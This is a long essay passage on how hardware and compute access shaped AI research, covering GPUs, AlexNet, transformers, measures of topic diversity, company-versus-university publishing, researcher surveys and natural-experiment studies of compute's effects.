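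A researcher who met that obstacle had good reason to choose another topic, but it is less clear whether the field lost anything. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions of the network and looked for the hierarchy of parts and wholes that capsules are supposed to find, but did not find it. In one typical network, capsules in the middle layers sent their output to nearly the same place whatever the image showed. By the fourth layer, ten of its sixteen capsules had stopped responding because the training signal shrank to almost nothing on its way back through the layers.

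The best capsule network had reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the best networks of other kinds reached about 90%. That gap alone is poor evidence of a flaw in the capsule design, since engineers had spent far more effort and computing power on the other networks. The missing hierarchy is better evidence, because the networks that lacked it were small and ran well enough on existing machines. A different capsule design might still work, and better tools might have helped somebody find it, but slow hardware does not explain why the 2017 design failed.

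### Graphics cards for gamers

Neural networks eventually ran on graphics cards, which were developed for video games. Games need the same simple arithmetic done for huge numbers of pixels at once, and millions of people were willing to pay for it. In 1976 Moravec pointed out that the price of electronics usually fell tenfold every five years, but could fall a hundredfold when a mass market opened, as with transistor radios and pocket calculators. Graphics cards fit this pattern, though he did not foresee the market for games.

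Until 2007, anyone who wanted to run a neural network on a graphics card had to express its calculations as drawing operations. A few groups did so from 2005, with modest gains. Then Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write for its cards in a language much like C.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a single GTX 280 gaming card to cut the training time of a 100-million-parameter network from several weeks to about a day. Recent networks of the same type at the time had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. For a 45-million-parameter network, the card processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core CPU needed more than a day.

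The speedup depended heavily on the method. Training was up to 72 times faster when it consisted of a few multiplications of large grids of numbers, but only about ten times faster for a network that divided the image into overlapping patches and needed many small multiplications. For sparse coding, another method of learning from unlabelled data, it was 5 to 15 times faster. Two methods that took equally long to train on a CPU could therefore differ sevenfold in training time on the new card, for reasons unrelated to how well they learned. The hardware clearly favoured some methods over others, and the measurements showing this do not depend on hindsight.

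Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, changed little besides the hardware. They used plain backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm", and added slightly distorted copies of the training images, a trick that other researchers had published in 2003. The same model of card ran the algorithm about 40 times faster than a CPU, so training their best network took 114 hours instead of about six months. It misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, a record. The previous best had misread 39, with a more complicated method. The gain was tiny, but many researchers had thought that plain deep networks could not be trained well at all.

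Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro had been growing 100-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold gain equals five to eight years of ordinary progress. This is a rough indication of how much later deep learning might have come if researchers on small budgets had had to wait for better CPUs.

AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, came two years later from three researchers at the University of Toronto. Alex Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for a smaller set of images when Ilya Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet, and Hinton was the senior researcher. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining it. The cards were GTX 580s, which cost about $500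 each at launch, and a training run took five to six days. The network had 60 million parameters, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that described it, credits a very efficient GPU program with speeding up training.

Google had taken another route the same year. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections in three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) then trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four gaming cards. Hooker mentions only four cards in total. A rich company could therefore have built large neural networks without gaming cards, but the cards let university departments and students working at home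 build them too. Without the cards, deep learning might have come a few years later, with fewer people able to work on it from the start.

Consumer hardware changed the course of AI in this case without anyone having to lend a computer to a research project. It did so because millions of people bought graphics cards for themselves, which made the cards cheap and paid for better ones.

Slow links between volunteers' computers would also have made training hard to share out, a problem these researchers had already met. Cireşan and colleagues ruled out a cluster of computers because messages between them took too long. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying the updates for 250 million parameters over ordinary office network cable would take at least eight seconds, while a graphics card needed only milliseconds to compute them for one image. They used consumer graphics cards but bought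 fast data-centre links to connect them.

### The transformer and the chips it runs on

Once GPUs had become the standard machine, researchers began to design networks for them, most importantly the transformer. Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of what they have read. A recurrent network cannot update its summary at the tenth word until it has the summary from the ninth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that this makes training time grow with the length of the text, no matter how many processors are available.

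A transformer compares tokens directly with one another, a step known as attention, instead of keeping a running summary. Each token carries a marker of its position. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent network takes 1,000 steps one after another. A transformer layer makes up to a million comparisons, but none depends on the result of another, so a GPU can do huge numbers of them at the same time. Doubling the length of the passage doubles the recurrent network's steps and quadruples the transformer's comparisons. The transformer does more arithmetic in fewer sequential steps, a tradeoff that suits a chip with thousands of processors but not a single fast processor.

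The transformer's designers chose its structure partly to fit the hardware. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes the step-by-step nature of recurrent networks as a basic constraint on training. It reports record translation quality after as little as twelve hours on eight GPUs. Attention also helps with long texts, because it gives direct access to the beginning, which recurrent networks tend to forget.

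*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the transformer's parallel advantage over recurrent networks exists only in training, when the whole text is already available. When a transformer generates text, it still produces one token at a time, as a recurrent network does. A field that had used most of its computing power to serve users, and little to train models, would have had less reason to switch to transformers.

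It is harder to say whether the transformer's success was luck. GPUs existed because of games, and the transformer suited them, so in that sense it won a hardware lottery. But Raina and colleagues had noted in 2009 that single processors were reaching a limit on power use, and that manufacturers were getting most of their gains by adding cores. If physical limits were pushing every manufacturer toward parallel chips, a design that could use them had an advantage on almost any future hardware. Gaming would then explain the timing of the shift to parallel designs better than the reason for it.

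Since then, hardware and research have influenced each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) stresses that researchers also shape hardware, and that new tools tend to reflect methods that are already popular. Hooker explains that a chip pays for itself only if customers use it for more than three years, so designers build for models with proven commercial uses.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several rounds. But many text diffusion models are built from transformer layers, so these chips can do most of their arithmetic well.

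### Hindsight and forecasts

Hooker and Moravec both chose their cases after they knew how things had turned out. If neural networks had also failed on GPUs, nobody would now write about the decades they lost to bad hardware. Ideas that would have worked but never had suitable machines are missing from the record. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The cases therefore cannot show how often hardware leads researchers to favor the wrong idea.

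Several groups usually arrived at the same idea. Three groups or individuals came up with backpropagation. Cireşan and colleagues cite GPU networks from 2005 and 2009, and Raina's group was working independently in 2009. If Krizhevsky had never tried ImageNet, somebody else would probably have trained a large network on gaming cards within a few years. This makes any one person or laboratory look less important and hardware more important, because the later groups all had cheap programmable cards.

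The available data changed along with the GPUs, because ImageNet was new and much larger than earlier image collections. Krizhevsky's first GPU program and the record-breaking digit reader both ran on small sets of images, and neither set off a boom. A small team at that date probably needed GPUs, but GPUs were not enough without the data. No one can tell from the history alone how much each contributed.

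Forecasts are a fairer test than explanations made afterward, and Moravec's have a mixed record. In 1976 he expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power for human-level AI. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of the power required about a hundredfold, to 100 million MIPS, and he expected home computers to reach it before 2030. His 1998 forecast has held up well. The best gaming cards now perform roughly that many arithmetic operations a second, and AI became widely useful in the same decade, although training it took far larger machines.

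Moravec was less successful at predicting the method. In a 1998 reply to a commenter, he wrote that designs more specialized than neural networks seemed much superior for robots, because robots had fast serial processors while brains had to make do with masses of slow components. Hardware then moved toward masses of simple processors working in parallel, and neural networks took over. Because Moravec linked the type of chip to the type of AI before anyone knew the outcome, his reasoning supports the "different" claim better than most of the cases told in hindsight. But it concerns how processors are built, and has little to do with who owns them. A million home computers might have favoured the methods Moravec expected if they had serial processors, but would have favoured neural networks small enough to fit on one card if they had gaming cards.

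## Counts of papers and surveys of researchers

Hooker and Moravec picked a few episodes whose outcomes they already knew. Counting every paper in a field avoids that problem because it includes dead ends, provided somebody wrote them up. Several groups have counted AI papers, and others have asked researchers what holds them back. The counts show universities losing ground wherever research needs a lot of compute. This seems to conflict with the main survey on the subject, in which researchers said talent and data limited them more than compute did.

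### Measuring variety

Testing whether research has narrowed requires a measure of its variety. One option is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. For research, it is the sum of the squares of each topic's share of papers. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 25 on each of four topics. The index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of topics, 4. Ten years later the field publishes 1,000 papers, 700 on one topic and 100 on each of the other three. The index is now 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and the effective number of topics has dropped to 1.9.

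Shannon entropy, another common measure, is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all topics, where p is a topic's share. Here a higher value means more variety, not less. In the example, entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.94.

Every topic in this example grew, the three small ones from 25 papers a year to 100. Both measures still show less variety because they use only shares. For anyone worried that a neglected method will die out for lack of people, the number of papers is more useful.

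Two other measures account for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, the Rao–Stirling index multiplies the two shares together and by the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. A field split evenly between two kinds of image classifier, with a distance of 0.1, scores 0.05. A field split evenly between image classifiers and theorem provers, with a distance of 0.9, scores 0.45. Weitzman's measure adds up distances and ignores shares, so a topic with one paper can count as much as a topic with ten thousand.

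*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022; first released in 2020) applied these measures to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The researchers downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and used subject labels and vocabulary to pick out those on AI. They then ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It found 750 topics, including one that contained "proof", "theorems" and "conjectures". The researchers dropped 193 topics that were too general or too hard to interpret. They treated two topics as close if the same papers often contained both.

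The measures that use shares rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The researchers repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, another topic model, and equal numbers of papers from each year. In most versions variety again rose and then stopped rising, and in some it fell slightly. "Narrowing" therefore overstates this result, because AI research became more varied during the first years of the deep learning boom and then stayed about as varied, although topics related to symbolic AI lost share.

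These measures count topics, but the argument over whether computing power steers AI research is mostly about methods. If researchers in translation, medical imaging and robotics all switched to transformers, they would still be working on three topics, and the index would not change. The field could therefore have converged on one method after 2017 even if the index stayed level. The data also end before ChatGPT's release.

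### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with papers that had none. They drew 1,000 of each at random and repeated the draw 30 times. The samples have to be the same size because a larger sample is more likely to include rare topics. A topic that appears in one paper per thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 and a 99% chance in a sample of 5,000.

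Company research was less varied than academic research on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and ways to make GPUs run faster. Academics did more work on medical imaging, epidemics, law and ethics, and swarm optimization, in which many simple candidate solutions search for an answer together.

The difference is less clear for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues estimated how being a company affected the variety of an organization's research, using the 188 organizations with at least 75 AI papers and adjusting for number of papers and year. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of this calculation, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organizations, alongside Google and Microsoft, though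 the margins of error were wide. The divide may instead be between a few rich, famous institutions and everyone else. Those four universities also write the most papers with companies, so company influence is one possible reason for their narrowness.

Companies are unlikely to have caused the levelling-off in variety just by publishing more. The 15 most active ones took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and slightly under a fifth in early 2020. If companies held variety down, they probably did it by influencing other researchers. Papers with a company author had about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and the ratio was still about two to one after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for year, topic and number of collaborators. Academics evidently read company work. But companies also hire people who would have written widely cited papers anywhere,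 and Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found a similar gap in a different set of about 9,250 papers, all with code released by their authors, in computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Academics alone wrote about 80% of them, mixed teams 15%, and companies alone 5%. Academic papers had higher Shannon entropy in all four fields, again in samples of equal size. Papers with a company author also combined topics in more familiar ways.

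Mixed teams chose topics much as company-only teams did, while purely academic teams remained distinct. The same held for publishing habits, with about 23% of the academic papers going on to full publication, compared with 14% of the mixed teams' papers and 5% of the companies'. Houssard takes this as a sign that one company author is enough to pull a project toward industry's interests. But the choice of topic may also lead to the partnership, since a university group that works on recommendation systems has more reason to look for a company partner than one that works on expert systems. Variety also depends on what one counts, since company teams used a wider mix of programming languages than academics, who often wrote only in Python.

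*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets in academic and industry papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. The two groups' papers became more alike, especially after a major change in technology, and the exchange of ideas between them became more even. This could have happened because companies captured academic research, or because both groups adopted methods that worked, as Sutton's essay would suggest.

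### Research that needs heavy compute

Counts of who builds large models show a much bigger change. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that needed the most compute for their time. Universities built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

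The researchers then looked at 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest sub-fields of machine learning. They counted terms such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "distributed computing" in the abstracts. A 10% rise in these terms went with a 1.73% fall in the share of a topic's papers written only by academics, and a 2.76% fall for language modelling. If that share were 80%, a 1.73% fall would take it to 78.6%. Doubling the number of compute terms would take it to about 70%, assuming the same relation held for larger changes.

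This figure does little to explain why the share fell. Companies may enter a topic because it looks profitable and bring their compute with them, so their arrival may cause the rise in compute terms. A technical breakthrough could attract both companies and chips. An academic who takes on a company co-author also drops out of the academic-only count without changing topic or method. Some authors may write "large-scale" because it is fashionable.

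Besiroglu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about who builds large models, but weaker evidence about what other researchers would have studied with more compute.

### Large models on four GPUs

Most academics can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they study and adapt models that companies have released. Besiroglu and colleagues found early evidence of this at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2021, 65 papers there, about 3% of the total, used or studied Google's BERT language model or close relatives of it.

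In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted by eight conferences for work on foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt to their own purposes. Foundation-model papers made up 2% of the accepted papers in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024.

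They collected 6,517 papers, including some that one conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. The senior author worked at a university for 4,851 of the papers and at a company for 1,425. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few teams used far more. Only 13% of the papers dealt with a model's initial training, while 36% dealt with adapting a trained model and 49% with running one. Authors used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, more than any others.

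The GPU figures are unreliable because only about one paper in six gave a number. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors. For 140 papers they had both a published GPU count and one from the author, and in 46% of these cases the author reported more GPUs in the survey than in the paper. Several authors explained that they had left some experiments out of the final version.

A rise from 2% to 35% in two years is a very large shift, even if some authors only adopted a fashionable term. Most of these academics made the shift with a handful of chips, so a lack of compute did not keep them from using the companies' preferred method, though it may have kept them from building rivals to it. When a company spends millions of dollars training a model and then gives it away, academics can study that kind of model without paying to train one. This seldom happens with neglected methods. In Arthur's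 terms, each free model raises the payoff for the next adopter. Companies could therefore steer academic research by what they give away, without withholding anything. But researchers would probably have switched to large language models anyway, since the models worked well and the public had started using them.

### GPUs and citations

If more compute led to more influence, papers from well-equipped teams should get more citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, with 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to find the GPUs each paper mentioned, and checked its output against 400 papers they had read themselves. Only 5,360 papers gave both the type and number of GPUs.

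For each of these papers, the researchers multiplied the number of chips in the largest setup by the peak speed of one chip. The median rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. Four of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, reach the 2025 figure.

The main analysis used only 2,194 papers, all from 2020 to 2023, to give them time to collect citations. The researchers ranked each paper by citations against others on the same topic from the same year. After they allowed for conference, team size and number of institutions, ten times the GPU capability went with a rise of 3.52 percentile points. A team that went from one chip to ten of the same kind could expect to move from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. GPU capability explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in rank. With another way of ranking citations, the rise was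 1.26 points and could have been due to chance.

GPUs were also far more concentrated than citations. In each year, the best-equipped fifth of the papers had 84–90% of the total GPU capability but 27–32% of the citations. Hao and colleagues likewise found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between total chip speed and citations. The accepted and rejected ICLR conference papers they compared had used similar hardware.

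These results count against the idea that a team needs many chips to be noticed, but they do not test whether compute affects what researchers study. Chen and colleagues compared each paper only with others on the same topic. If abundant compute made AI agents a popular topic and left few people working on syntax, the papers on each topic would still have ranks from 0 to 100, so the main result would not show the shift between topics. The data also omit projects that researchers never started because they lacked chips, and the hardware behind models that researchers rent online, since a paper that relies on such a model may not mention a GPU.

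### What researchers say they lack

The most detailed survey on this question comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its staff surveyed AI researchers in the United States, mostly in June 2022, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished were academics. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published the first results, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller analysis.

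| Question | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| What would you spend on first if your budget doubled? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one over compute in the past two years. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute. A compute shortage may therefore affect the size of experiments more than the choice of subject. One respondent complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors could not afford more.

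Academics and company researchers reported similar hours of GPU use on their most compute-intensive projects, while Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors at NeurIPS in 2021 used hardware five times as powerful. Both findings can be true because GPU-hours don't account for chip speed, so an hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on the newest data-centre chip. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips. Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access, but according to CSET, most did not see compute as a major reason to leave for a company.

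The survey has weak points. Its organizers listed 27,172 authors from leading journals and conferences and 3,894 people in industry. If they wrote to everyone, fewer than 2% replied. Authors who had already published in leading venues were also the least likely to have been shut out by a lack of chips. The answers also predate ChatGPT and the rush into foundation models.

A more recent survey by Hao and colleagues asked about the hardware behind finished papers, so it could not cover abandoned projects. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) received 475 responses to a survey of researchers for its report on the field's future. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. TechSpot reported that 76% thought adding compute and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely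 to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

Among those who chose to answer the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. People interested in symbolic methods were probably more likely to answer those questions.

AI has advanced a great deal since these researchers replied, so their answers are poor evidence of what scaling can achieve and more useful as a record of what they believed. At about the time three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling would be enough, a third of the papers at leading conferences dealt with foundation models. Some researchers may have been following money, tools or reviewers' tastes instead of their own view of the best route, much as Dasgupta and Maskin's model would predict. But the respondents and the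 papers' authors were not all the same people, and a researcher can doubt that large models will ever match humans and still think them the most useful thing to work on now.

### Why the evidence clashes

The paper counts and the CSET survey could both be right if people choose projects to fit the compute they have. For example, 40 out of 100 researchers might want to train large models, but only 10 of those 40 have the chips. The other 30 would settle on topics that need little compute. If all 100 were asked a few years later whether a lack of compute had recently made them reject a project, those 30 would say no, because they had stopped considering such projects long before. The 10 with chips would say yes, because they would still want more.

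Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 ever wanted to train large models, and that all 10 have chips. The survey would get the same answers, even though hardly anyone had changed direction. In the real survey, the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, which is consistent with both cases.

Gelles and colleagues themselves raise this possibility of self-selection. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that such projects could fill several lifetimes. This researcher had adapted to a shortage and did not seem to mind. Others may have adapted without noticing, so they could not report it in a questionnaire. Surveys rely on what people remember about their decisions, and few people can say what they would have studied in a different department with different machines.

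The best way to test whether researchers fit their projects to the computing power they have would be to hand out compute by lottery and follow the winners and losers for several years. If they do, the winners would move to other topics and methods. If compute matters less than critics think, the winners would carry on as before, perhaps with larger experiments, and some would leave the new chips idle. The lottery should include people who had not asked for compute, because applicants already have a use in mind.

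A cheaper test would be to ask new doctoral students what they would study with unlimited compute, then compare their answers with the topics they chose. Klinger and colleagues suggest tracking researchers who move from universities to companies, though many probably move because they already want to change topic. Economists often look instead for an outside event that suddenly makes compute more useful or easier to get, as Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed did with the 2012 ImageNet contest.

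If researchers do fit their projects to their machines, giving universities more compute could reduce the variety of AI research. Klinger and colleagues list it among the ways to protect that variety. But academics who lack chips may be adding to the variety by working on things that don't need them, and with a large new cluster they might train another language model instead. The narrow research profiles of the most prestigious American universities may be a sign of this, although those universities differ from the rest in many ways besides compute. Funders could reserve the compute for neglected methods, but they would have to decide which methods deserve it, and applicants would know more about that than the funders.

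## Studies that try to isolate cause

Because compute isn't assigned to researchers at random, economists look for natural experiments, which are events that gave some researchers more compute than others for reasons that had little to do with what those researchers wanted to study. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a difference between them that appears after the event is probably due to the compute.

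Suppose one university gets its first computer in 1955, and over the next five years simulations rise from 2% to 7% of its papers. At a similar university that still has no computer, they rise from 2% to 4%. About 2 of the first university's 5 percentage points would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the computer is 3 points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The estimate can be wrong if something else happened at the first university in 1955, such as a large grant, because it then includes the grant's effect.

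Also comparing subjects helps with that problem. A grant to the whole university should help historians as well as physicists, while a computer in 1955 would mostly help physicists. Suppose physics output grew by 30% and history output by 20% at the university with a computer, and by 12% and 10% at the other. The gap between subjects is 10 percentage points at the first university and 2 at the second, so the computer's estimated effect is the extra 8 points. This method, called a triple difference, still fails if the grant was for physics alone.

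### Early computers on campus

Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, applied both calculations to the first digital computers at American universities. They used old surveys and university archives to date 2,200 installations at 184 universities, then matched them with each university's publications. The first machines arrived in 1951, and the last research-intensive university got one in 1969.

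Similar universities often got similar machines years apart. New York University and the University of Chicago both started with a UNIVAC I, which cost $1.5 million in 1951. NYU got its machine in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while Chicago got its machine in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. Few researchers could rely on another university's computer instead. Oregon State had an arrangement with a centre at UCLA, but its staff had to travel there to fix their programs.

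To compare subjects, Aldighieri and Malpassi checked how often papers from 1940 to 1944 mentioned things like slide rules, punched cards and calculation by hand. This measure predates digital computers, so a subject could not score highly just because it became fashionable in the 1950s.

Ten years after installing a computer, a university was publishing about 25 more papers a year that mentioned computers. In the physical sciences, calculation-heavy subjects had gained about 15% in papers and 22% in citations per paper relative to other subjects. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. The life and health sciences showed no clear effect, perhaps because early reliance on calculation in those fields did not predict well who would use a computer.

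A separate set of estimates compares universities one subject at a time. After a computer arrived, output rose by about 31% in subjects that had relied heavily on calculation and by about 17% in those that had hardly used it. Computers may have caused the 17% rise, but so could a general increase in funding at the same universities, which would also inflate the 31%. The difference between the two figures is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

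Aldighieri and Malpassi found that after a university got a computer, the empirical share of its papers fell, while the shares of methods, simulation and theory rose. This is the result closest to the argument about AI. Universities still published more empirical papers than before, but the other kinds grew faster. The gain in theory was the least certain. It appeared in fields like plasma physics, where scientists had long had the equations but could not solve them. To classify the papers, Aldighieri and Malpassi had a language model read 177,243 of them and label each as empirical work, theory, methods, simulation or something else. They then used these labels to train a simpler program that could classify papers without the full text.

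Aldighieri and Malpassi also compared individual papers, allowing for author, year, university and topic. Papers that mentioned computers were 4.3 percentage points less likely to be empirical, 3.6 points more likely to be about methods and 2.8 points more likely to be simulations. These are only associations, since authors chose which projects to take to the computer. The same papers were also 1.8 points less likely to be theory, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that computers produced the growth in theory. The labels are also imperfect, as the program matched the language model on only about 82% of a test set. Simulations made up only about 1% of all papers, so small labelling errors could affect the simulation result.

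Salary, data and secrecy are unlikely to explain much of this, because the scientists stayed in universities, published openly and did not receive large datasets along with the machine. Funding is a bigger concern. If a university that bought a computer also got new federal money for physics in particular, even the triple difference would overstate the computer's effect. The number of authors also grew faster in calculation-heavy subjects, so part of the shift may have come from new people rather than from existing staff changing their work.

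### How far the result carries over to AI

The study shows that access to computing can change the methods scientists use within a few years. Computer papers drew on recent work, but they also cited older work than other papers did, often ideas that few people had cited for years. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson set out a method for forecasting the weather by calculation, but nobody could carry it out usefully until a computer did in 1950. Neural networks were in a similar position before graphics cards. This suggests that more compute would help an AI method that researchers understand but don't have the computing power to run, and would do much less for one that still lacks a working design.

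The jump in computing power was far larger than most AI researchers will experience. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about a thousand times faster than its mechanical predecessors. Among the teams that Hao and colleagues studied, going from the median of four GPUs to the mean of 46 would give a team only about twelve times as many chips. A first computer may change a scientist's methods even if extra GPUs only make experiments bigger.

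Ownership was also different. Universities put about half of their computers in shared centres, and the National Science Foundation, which paid for some of them, required campus-wide access. Professors chose which problems to work on. The study is therefore about the amount of compute and cannot show what happens when a few companies own most of it and decide who may use it and for what. The machines were also general-purpose. A campus computer of 1960 could run a logic program or a small neural network, while a modern AI chip is much better suited to neural networks.

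Computers also seem to have broadened research. The number of topics per paper rose most in the subjects that had relied on calculation. But Aldighieri and Malpassi entered a zero whenever a university published nothing in a subject in a given year, so publishing more often would raise the average even if no paper covered more topics.

### The 2012 shock

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied a sudden change instead of a gradual rollout. AlexNet's largely unexpected win in the 2012 ImageNet contest made graphics chips valuable for AI research. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which they judged deep learning had barely affected.

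The two kinds of conference had not always followed parallel trends before 2012, so an ordinary difference-in-differences could mislead. Ahmed and Wahed instead compared each AI conference with, in effect, a weighted mix of other conferences that had followed the same path until 2012. The mix's later path is a forecast of what would have happened at the AI conference without the deep learning boom. If the forecast for one year is 30 papers from large technology companies and the AI conference has 75, the estimated effect is 45 papers.

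The table gives the average gap between the actual number and the forecast. The first column counts a paper once for every group that has an author on it, and the second divides the credit among the authors and their employers. University ranks come from the QS world ranking.

| Group | Papers per conference per year, full credit | With credit divided |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
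| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The columns differ because so many of the new papers were joint work. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference each year, while papers by companies alone rose by only 8. In the first column, a paper by Google and Stanford adds one to both groups. When credit is divided, every group of universities below the top 50 has a minus sign, which means fewer papers than forecast. Such a group may still have published more than it did before 2012.

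The main pattern held up in several tests. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on large technology companies when they assumed the shock had come in 2009, or had hit software engineering instead. With a different university ranking, the loss for ranks 201–300 was still about 15 papers, but the loss for ranks 301–500 could have been due to chance. The estimates for companies may still be too high, because a company that moves staff from other subjects into AI lowers the forecast while raising the actual number. Ahmed and Wahed accept this possibility, especially for the later years.

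It is much harder to say that compute was the reason. Large technology companies had more chips than universities, but they also had private data and could pay some AI scientists millions of dollars a year. Ahmed and Wahed describe all three advantages. Large companies outside technology gained nothing, so money alone was probably not enough, but those companies also lacked the data, the engineers and perhaps the interest.

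One attempt to test the role of compute more directly used OpenAI's estimates of how much compute each year's best-known AI models had needed. Companies gained more in years when the figure was higher. But there is only one figure per year for the whole field, and salaries, datasets and public excitement were growing over the same period, any of which could have produced the same pattern.

The study also gives much better evidence of who published at the leading conferences than of what they studied. A professor at a university ranked 250th might have given up a topic for lack of chips, or might have kept it and had more papers rejected. Either would appear as the same drop in published papers. Ahmed and Wahed's only evidence on topics is the words in abstracts. At one large AI conference between 2012 and 2018, technology companies used terms like "deep learning" more than lower-ranked universities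 did, while those universities wrote more about older statistical methods and the cost of computation. That fits their argument, but they don't compare these years with the years before 2012, so it is the same kind of evidence as the counts of papers.

### Researchers with two employers

Companies and universities employ different people, which makes their papers hard to compare. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) avoids this problem by studying 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time. It compares papers that the same person wrote in the same year, some with a company team and some with a university team.

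Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University, also worked at Facebook. In 2018 she published a paper with industry colleagues on whether results in reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error, were reliable. That year she also published papers with only university colleagues on cancer treatment in mice, the ethics of chatbots and the control of a smart wheelchair.

At top conferences, papers with company involvement got about three times as many citations over five years as papers without it (115 against 38). Among papers by researchers with two posts, the difference was 71%. Yue estimated it at 12–44% after adjusting for the person, the year, the university and the co-authors' experience. Most of the original gap therefore arose because companies hire people whose work is widely cited anyway. This probably also explains most of the two-to-one citation ratio that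 Klinger and colleagues found between company and academic papers.

The highest estimate, 44%, comes from a calculation in which a few very highly cited papers count heavily. Giving those papers less weight produces the 12% estimate, and ranking each paper against others in its field gives a rise of about 3.5 percentile points. All three estimates compare a paper with only company affiliations to one with none. Only about 5% of the papers were entirely corporate, and the typical joint paper would gain less because only some of its affiliations are corporate.

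Papers with company involvement were also about 7 percentage points more likely to be in computer science, 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine, and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry. Because few of the papers studied were in medicine or biochemistry to begin with, these are drops of about a half in medicine and three-quarters in biochemistry.

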